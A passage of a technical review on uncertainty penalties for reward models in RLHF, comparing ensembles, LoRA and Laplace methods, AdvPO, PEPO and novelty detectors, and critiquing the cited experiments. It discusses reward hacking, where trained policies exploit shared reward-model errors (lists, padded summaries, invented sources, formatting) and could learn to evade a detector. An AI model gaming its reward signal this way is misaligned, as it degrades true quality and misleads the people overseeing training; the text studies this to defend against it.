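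Checkpoint selection also favored AdvPO. For PPO, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts. For AdvPO, they looked for a high proxy reward without a continuous rise in uncertainty. When a run overoptimizes, the true quality of the policy can easily have fallen by the time the proxy reward peaks. Selecting the PPO checkpoint by AdvPO's rule would have shown how much of the improvement came from training and how much from checkpoint selection.

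The LoRA ensemble's result conflicts with the success of UP-RLHF. AdvPO beat the penalized LoRA ensemble by more than it beat plain PPO, which suggests this ensemble was worse than no penalty. The researchers tried both ordinary LoRA members and the diverse version from Zhai and colleagues, and reported whichever did better on each dataset. It's unclear whether the adapters, the penalty coefficient or something else caused this result.

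The researchers left tests with models of around 70 billion parameters to future work. Ono and colleagues later found that AdvPO usually beat plain Dr.GRPO, but their tests used smaller reward models.

### More consistent policies with the same average

In 2025, Banerjee and colleagues tested whether accounting for uncertainty makes training more reliable from one run to the next. They trained 80 copies of GPT-2 with ordinary PPO and 80 with a variance-aware version. The rewards came from ten 2-billion-parameter reward models, and the researchers used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to evaluate the trained policies.

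The average gold reward was 0.31 with ordinary PPO and 0.34 with the variance-aware version, not a significant difference. But the standard deviation between policies fell from 0.28 to 0.11, and the number of policies that did worse than the starting policy fell from about 23 of the 80 (29%) to 4 (5%). Averaging can't explain these differences, because both versions used the mean of the ten models.

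Instead of subtracting uncertainty from the reward, the variance-aware version uses it to set the strength of the KL penalty for each response. It maximizes the average of

$$\bar r(x,y)-\sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the ten rewards. The best policy for this objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{\bar r(x,y)-\mu(x)}{\sigma^2(x,y)}-1\Big),$$

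with $\mu(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula that Banerjee and colleagues print leaves out $\mu(x)$, which would make the best policy depend on the arbitrary zero point of the rewards. When the variance is very large, the exponent is close to −1, so the response keeps about 37% of its reference probability almost regardless of its reward. An ordinary penalty would keep pushing such a response down.

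The comparison is flawed because ordinary PPO used a KL coefficient of 1, while the variance-aware version used the variance as its coefficient. If the variances were mostly above 1, the variance-aware policies had a stronger KL penalty and stayed closer to their common starting point. That would make them more alike even if the variances were useless. A constant KL coefficient equal to the average variance would have been a better baseline.

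Banerjee and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy, Mistral-7B, using a prompted language model instead of a trained reward model. The language model gave each response an interval of scores between 1 and 100. The training reward was a random number from the interval, and the "true" reward was its midpoint. This made the variance exactly right, which is not possible with a real reward model. The average reward again barely changed, and the share of policies that scored below the starting policy fell from 36% to 7% with one of the three prompted models, from 18% to 6% with another and from 48% to 41% with the third.

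The strength of the KL penalty could matter here too. An interval from 40 to 60 has a variance of 33, so the variance-aware policy is penalized 33 times as heavily as the ordinary one for the same change in log-probability. On a scale from 1 to 10, an interval from 4 to 6 has a variance of only 0.33. In an experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the method's advantage was smaller on the narrow scale. The variance between ordinary policies was 4.5 times that between variance-aware ones on the wide scale and 1.8 times on the narrow one. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage to less variation in uncertainty between responses, but the weaker KL penalty may also have contributed.

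### A worst case over policies

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of pessimism without a separate reward model. Its method, PEPO, trains two or three LoRA policies with a variant of DPO, each on a different part of the preference data. It then gives each response the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it, apart from a correction for each prompt, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

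A small example shows how this differs from averaging:

| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Average | Lowest, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| C | 10% | 60% | 35% | 20% |

Averaging the policies makes B the least likely response, but using the lowest probability that either policy gives each response makes B the most likely, because both give it a reasonable probability. To sample exactly from this worst-case distribution, the software draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability for that response divided by the drawing policy's own. In the example, it accepts half of the draws. When the policies differ more, it rejects more draws and takes longer. For their larger experiments, Barla and colleagues therefore used a faster approximation that combines the policies token by token.

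With models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, ordinary DPO improved for a few epochs and then got much worse on AlpacaEval2, an instruction-following benchmark. With enough ensemble members, PEPO improved and then stayed stable. Its best win rates against the starting models were 76.1% for Llama and 87.2% for Mistral, while the better of two other methods designed to prevent overoptimization reached 70.7% and 82.8%. Adding more members eventually hurt the 7-billion-parameter models because each policy had less data to learn from.

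This is encouraging evidence for worst-case rules at a realistic scale. But the main comparisons are with DPO and its variants, not with an average of the same LoRA policies, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the worst-case rule and how much comes from having several policies.

### Would a KL penalty or a larger reward model do as well?

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping in their experiments, so an uncertainty penalty improves on a KL penalty only if it raises the gold reward at a given KL divergence. Zhai and colleagues report that, on summarization, UP-RLHF reached a higher gold reward than ordinary RLHF at a smaller KL divergence. A stronger KL penalty probably could not have produced this improvement, but the more complex reward model alone might have.

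Coste and colleagues found that ensembles with a small KL penalty prevented overoptimization without reducing performance. This supports using the ensemble and KL penalties together, though again the reward models were small. They also trained policies against single reward models with several KL coefficients, and usually ended the curves at a KL divergence of 150, where the decline was already visible. AdvPO's tests at 7 billion parameters used KL coefficients of 0 and 0.05, with no search for the best value for plain PPO.

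There is less evidence on whether to spend a fixed amount of memory on one large reward model or several small ones. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization*, a penalized 7-billion-parameter reward model beat a penalized ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models on both datasets. AdvPO beat that ensemble by 12.5 points and plain PPO by 11 points on HH, and beat each by 57 points on TL;DR. So the three smaller models, with averaging and a penalty, seem to have done about as well as one larger model with neither, though the researchers did not report a direct comparison.

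### The evidence by method

In the table, B and M stand for billions and millions of parameters. Monte Carlo dropout and epinets have no entries because no one appears to have published an experiment that uses either as a reward penalty.

| Method | Study | Reward model size | Optimization | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Coste and colleagues | 44M in the 10,000-step runs | Best-of-n and PPO | Up to 70% better in best-of-n; less overoptimization in PPO |
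| Deep ensemble | *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization* | Three of 3B | PPO | Lost to one penalized 7B model |
| Deep ensemble | Ono and colleagues | Three, each under 3B | Reinforcement learning | Worse than no penalty in four of six settings |
| Deep ensemble, variance sets the KL penalty | Banerjee and colleagues | Ten of 2B | PPO | Similar average reward; fewer policies worse than the start |
| LoRA ensemble | Shun Zhang and colleagues | | Best-of-n | Similar benefit to deep ensembles |
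| LoRA ensemble | Zhai and colleagues | Five adapters on 7B | Reinforcement learning | Higher gold reward; effect of the penalty isolated only at 350M |
| LoRA ensemble | *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization* | | PPO | Lost to AdvPO by more than plain PPO did |
| Monte Carlo dropout | | | | |
| Laplace approximation over LoRA weights | Yang and colleagues | 70M | Best-of-n | Higher gold reward, with and without an ensemble |
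| Last-layer uncertainty, penalty on each response | *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization* | 7B | PPO | Beat plain PPO 50 to 30 on TL;DR; unclear on HH |
| Last-layer uncertainty, AdvPO | *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization* | 7B | PPO | Beat PPO with the same references 55 to 39 on TL;DR and 35.5 to 25 on HH |
| Epinet | | | | |

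## Errors that the penalty misses

An uncertainty penalty lowers the reward of a bad response only if the uncertainty about that response is large. That uncertainty can be small because all the ensemble members make the same mistake, because the response's embedding resembles the training data, or because the preference data favor the wrong answer. The penalty can also lower the rewards of good and bad responses alike, which mostly slows learning.

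### Ensembles that share a backbone

Suppose each member's error on a response is the sum of a shared part, with standard deviation 0.9, and an individual part, with standard deviation 0.4. The members disagree by about 0.4, but the mean of five members is typically wrong by 0.92. Adding members can't reduce this error below 0.9.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much of this problem comes from a shared backbone. They pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch at 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each backbone five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. A finetune ensemble has five members from one pretraining run, and a pretrain ensemble has one member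 from each run.

Two of the three tasks used human preferences, one for TL;DR summaries and the other for Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. In the third, XSum/NLI, a classifier rewarded news summaries for being consistent with the article.

On held-out comparisons, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For the 3-billion-parameter models on TL;DR, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two of these models scored the same 64 summaries, they gave the same one the highest score only 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they did not.

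The models also overestimated the rewards of the summaries they picked. On average, a model assigned its pick a reward of 2.88, while other models from the same pretraining run assigned it 2.63 and models from other runs assigned it 2.35. Comparing models across fine-tuning seeds therefore revealed less than half of the excess found by comparing them across pretraining seeds. The true excess may be larger still, since neither comparison detects errors common to all 25 models.

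The table gives the percentage of prompts for which a larger T5 reward model scored the selected response above one from the starting policy. The penalty is one standard deviation, and n is 64 for TL;DR and 32 for the dialogues.

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Finetune ensemble, mean | Finetune ensemble, penalized | Pretrain ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
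| TL;DR, 220M | 68.5 | 70.0 | 70.3 | 72.1 | 73.1 |
| TL;DR, 770M | 79.2 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 85.0 | 84.7 |
| TL;DR, 3B | 85.3 | 87.3 | 87.2 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Dialogues, 220M | 72.7 | 74.1 | 73.5 | 75.2 | 74.8 |
| Dialogues, 770M | 75.9 | 77.6 | 77.2 | 79.2 | 77.9 |
| Dialogues, 3B | 77.9 | 80.5 | 78.8 | 81.6 | 79.7 |

Pretrain ensembles did better in every row. In reinforcement learning on the dialogues with 220-million-parameter reward models, halving the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the judge's reward from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single model and from 1.50 to 0.04 with the mean of a finetune ensemble. With a pretrain ensemble, the reward fell only from 1.75 to 1.22.

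The T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it judged, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not seen those data. Ensembles again beat single models on both human-preference tasks under this judge, but its ratings showed more overoptimization in reinforcement learning than the T5 judge's did.

### Habits that the members rewarded

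Even pretrain ensembles fail to prevent some undesirable behaviors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained separate policies against each 770-million-parameter member and against the mean of the pretrain ensemble, then measured simple properties of the policies' responses.

In the dialogue preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training, lists made up roughly half of the responses from the ensemble's policy and from the policies of three of the five members. On TL;DR, the ensemble's summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original post. On the news task, every policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

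These policies were trained against the ensemble's mean, so the experiment doesn't show what a penalty would have done. A penalty might have stopped the lists. If three members overrate a list by 1 and two score it correctly, the mean is 0.6 too high and the standard deviation is 0.55, so subtracting one standard deviation removes nearly all of the excess. If all five overrate it by 1, the standard deviation is zero and the penalty has no effect at any coefficient. The longer summaries are probably closer to this second case, although members that all reward length can still differ in how much.

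A developer can look for such habits without labels by counting lists, words or copied passages in the policy's responses and in the preference data. An error shared by the ensemble's members is the likely cause of a habit if separately trained policies pick it up, the raters showed no preference for it, and the ensemble's standard deviation stays small.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failure to the way ensembles estimate uncertainty, which is accurate near the decision boundary but too low far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same way. They suspect that Monte Carlo dropout and epistemic neural networks have the same weakness. The last-layer Laplace approximation is less prone to this problem because its standard deviation grows with distance from the training data in embedding space, but it fails when a bad response lies close to that data.

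### A bad response with a familiar embedding

Suppose an embedding has two features, polish and unusual formatting. As in the earlier two-feature example, 100 comparisons tested polish and none tested unusual formatting, so their weights have standard deviations of 0.22 and 1.

Two responses are each one unit more polished than a reference response. The first has ordinary formatting but cites invented sources, an error that neither the polish feature nor the formatting feature measures. The second is accurate, but its formatting is one unit more unusual.

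| Response | Predicted lead over the reference | Standard deviation | Lead minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented sources, ordinary format | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| Accurate, unusual format | 0.95 | 1.02 | −0.07 |

The two responses tie without the penalty, but with it the response with invented sources scores 0.8 higher. Another 10,000 comparisons of polish would cut the first standard deviation to about 0.02 but add no information about the sources. The standard deviation depends on the response's embedding and the training comparisons, not on the response's true quality, so any response whose embedding lies where training data are dense gets a small penalty.

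Every method that works only from a frozen embedding has this limit, including the last-layer Laplace approximation, small heads, epinets that take only the embedding as input, and dropout just before the head. Deep ensembles, LoRA ensembles, dropout throughout the backbone and the version of Laplace-LoRA that Yang and colleagues used can partly avoid it, because they also represent uncertainty about earlier layers. If one of those layers distinguishes real sources from invented ones, the difference can affect the spread of the rewards. These methods also fail when no layer makes that distinction, and the developer then needs a backbone that encodes more knowledge or a tool that looks the sources up.

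In the on-policy check described earlier, this failure causes large errors among the responses whose scores are least uncertain, as does a shared error. To tell the two apart, a developer can find pairs of policy responses with nearly identical embeddings and have several people compare each pair. If people consistently agree on which response is better, the embedding is missing something they noticed. If they split evenly, the reward model may be right to score the two responses alike.

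### More data, more confidence in the wrong reward

Bayes' rule treats the labels as evidence about what people want. If raters make the same mistake repeatedly, the posterior narrows around that mistake.

Suppose longer summaries are no better than shorter ones, but hurried raters choose the longer one 60% of the time. The correct weight on length is zero. With a prior precision of 1, the last-layer Laplace approximation gives:

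| Comparisons | Fitted weight | Standard deviation | Weight minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.39 |

The penalty on the error almost disappears even though the error hardly changes. A deep ensemble has the same problem because every member learns from the same labels.

The TL;DR experiment shows signs of such an error. Preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more, and training greatly amplified both tendencies. The raters may well have been right that a slightly longer summary is better, in which case the mistake was to assume that the benefit continues at twice the length.

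On the news task, the reward may have measured factual consistency correctly, since a short summary without numbers has fewer chances to contradict the article. But it did not measure whether the summary was informative, and no estimate of uncertainty about factual consistency would reveal that omission.

With biased labels, unlike with a shared extrapolation error, the habit is already more common among preferred responses than among rejected ones. More labels from the same raters shrink the standard deviation but not the error. To measure the error, the developer needs judgments from people with more time or better information than those raters had.

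### A penalty that mostly slows learning

Ensemble members can agree on which responses are better while disagreeing about the scale of the rewards. If the standard deviation of every lead is 30% of the lead, subtracting one standard deviation multiplies all leads by 0.7 and leaves the ranking unchanged. In reinforcement learning, this is equivalent to raising the KL coefficient by 43%, so the policy just moves less.

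The penalty lowered the win rate in nine of the table's twelve comparisons with the plain mean. The win rate fell most on the dialogues with 3-billion-parameter models, and the penalty helped most clearly with the smallest pretrain ensemble on TL;DR. These are best-of-n results, where shrinking all rewards equally has no effect, so the penalty must have changed which responses were selected. The drop may be partly an artifact of the judge, because a judge with the same errors as the reward models would give lower scores when the penalty avoids those errors.

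Reinforcement learning gave a similar result for finetune ensembles. On TL;DR, with 3-billion-parameter reward models and a KL coefficient of 0.1, the judge's reward was 1.07 with the mean and 0.81 with the penalty. By interpolation between the published runs, raising the KL coefficient to about 0.125 would have had the same effect. The penalty didn't lower the reward for the pretrain ensemble, which was 0.96 with the mean and 1.00 with the penalty. But runs with the same KL coefficient can have different KL divergences, so the finetune result may have occurred because the policy moved less, rather than because it learned worse behavior.

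A penalty is probably just slowing learning if the unpenalized policy shows no decline in true quality and the penalized policy is no better at the same KL divergence. A useful control is to shuffle the penalties among the responses to each prompt during training. If the policy trained with shuffled penalties is just as good, the uncertainties were not identifying the bad responses.

### Does conservative training cause reward hacking?

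A more serious objection to caution is that it makes reward hacking worse. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with DPO at three values of β. A higher β is more conservative because it keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. They then trained each version online on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The training reward was the mean of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, each trained on a bootstrap sample of UltraFeedback, and the true reward was the share of correct answers.

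To measure the damage, they divided the proxy reward and the accuracy by the absolute values of their starting points, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and added up the positive differences over training. The totals were 31, 43 and 146 for β values of 0.31, 1.0 and 2.4.

This experiment concerns conservatism in general and does not test an uncertainty penalty, because the policy maximized the plain mean of the three rewards. Sahoo and colleagues used the standard deviation only for analysis.

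The design doesn't support the broader claim either. β also set the strength of the KL penalty during online training, so the experiment can't separate its effects in the two stages. There was apparently one run per value of β. Three unrelated results fall in increasing order one time in six, so a rank correlation with three points can't reach the reported significance level of below 5%.

The damage measure is also unreliable. At the lowest β, the difference between the ratios was −3 million, probably because the starting accuracy was zero. The formula adds a constant of about $1.2\times10^{-7}$ to avoid dividing by zero, and an accuracy of 36% divided by that constant is 3 million. Any correct answer would then produce a huge negative difference, which the measure counts as zero damage. The least conservative policy could therefore have a low total whatever happened to its rewards.

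Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high β makes responses less varied and pushes them away from the reward models' training data. But the three policies had nearly the same entropy before online training (0.81 to 0.82), and the most conservative one gained entropy during it. Its responses were also closer to the training data. The proof in the appendix shows that entropy rises with β, the opposite of the proposition it is meant to prove. Only the disagreement between reward models changed as predicted, rising from 1.80 at the lowest β to 2.09 at the highest. A convincing test would hold the online KL penalty constant, repeat each run and report plain accuracy.

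### More varied members

The pretrain ensembles show that using different backbones helps with errors that come from a shared backbone. However, these ensembles took five pretraining runs at each size, and the largest models had 3 billion parameters. A developer of an 8-billion-parameter reward model could instead start from publicly available models by different companies, which differ in data and design as well as in seed. Eisenstein and colleagues did not test this approach.

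Variety can also come from inside one model. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model built from several expert networks, describes earlier designs that route each prompt to specialized experts and notes that such routing generally slows scoring.

Neither kind of variety corrects biased labels if all the ensemble members learn from the same ones. Training members on labels from different groups of raters could expose a bias that only some groups have, but it would also count real differences in taste as uncertainty.

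### Fresh labels on the policy's responses

Human judgments of a random sample of the policy's responses, as in the on-policy check, can reveal an error even when the ensemble members agree.

Retraining on the new labels can then correct a shared extrapolation error. It helps with errors from familiar embeddings only if it also updates the backbone, and with errors from biased data only if the new raters don't have the old bias. The policy also changes after each update, so the developer has to keep collecting labels as the policy trains.

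These points follow from how the methods work rather than from an experiment on reward models. The closest comparison is *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026), which penalized a simulated robot for planning routes on which an ensemble disagreed about what would happen next. Collisions rose from 26% to 34%. With 200 episodes per setting, that increase could be chance, but the penalty clearly wasn't preventing collisions. A small network trained on records of past collisions reduced them to 14%.

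The disagreement measured how predictable the robot's movements were, and its correlation with how close the robot was to an obstacle was below 0.15. The analogy to reward models is loose, because reward uncertainty at least concerns the quantity being maximized. Wang recommends rejecting any risk signal whose correlation with real outcomes is below 0.3. That threshold would be too strict for reward models, where even perfect variances can have a correlation of 0.34 or less with squared errors.

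### Detecting unfamiliar responses

Another option is to measure directly how unusual a response is, without a posterior. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network, only on ordinary responses from the policy, to predict the output of an intermediate layer of the frozen reward model. The network's prediction error tends to be larger on unusual responses, and the method subtracts a multiple of the squared error from the reward.

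The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the predictor trained on its answers to GSM8K problems. The tests also covered MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard, which includes other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in best-of-512 sampling:

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Detector alone |
|---|---|---|---|
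| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty added 9.6 points. The paper's headline figure of 15.5% is the relative gain of the penalized method's best result at any n (82.6%) over the reward model's result at n = 512. The penalized method's best result is 3.3 points higher than the reward model's best result.

Choosing the most familiar response without using the reward did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two tests. It also beat choosing at random. With n = 1, every method returns the same random response, so a random response on BigBench-Hard was right at most 17.3% of the time, the reward model's best result. The reward model was evidently so poor on these problems that the penalty helped mainly by overriding it.

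Some of the gain may come from penalizing formatting errors. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 responses was wrong and lacked the required answer format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. The detector favors responses that look like the policy's usual answers, which probably follow the format.

Accuracy depends on which features the predictor learns to reproduce. When it learned to reproduce a random network's output instead of the reward model's, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Larger predictors reproduced the features better but gave slightly lower final accuracy. The paper suggests this was because they had also become good at reproducing unfamiliar features.

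A detector can flag a response on which all ensemble members make the same mistake, but only if the response has unfamiliar features. The paper's theoretical guarantee avoids errors on familiar features by assuming that the reward model is exactly right on those features and that the true reward depends on nothing else. A detector would probably also miss the lists in the dialogue experiment. Because 8% of the preference data is in that format, a single list isn't unusual, even though the policy produces lists unusually often.

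All these results come from best-of-n sampling with a fixed policy. A policy trained against the penalized reward could learn to make wrong answers look familiar, and the paper does not test whether the detector would still work then.
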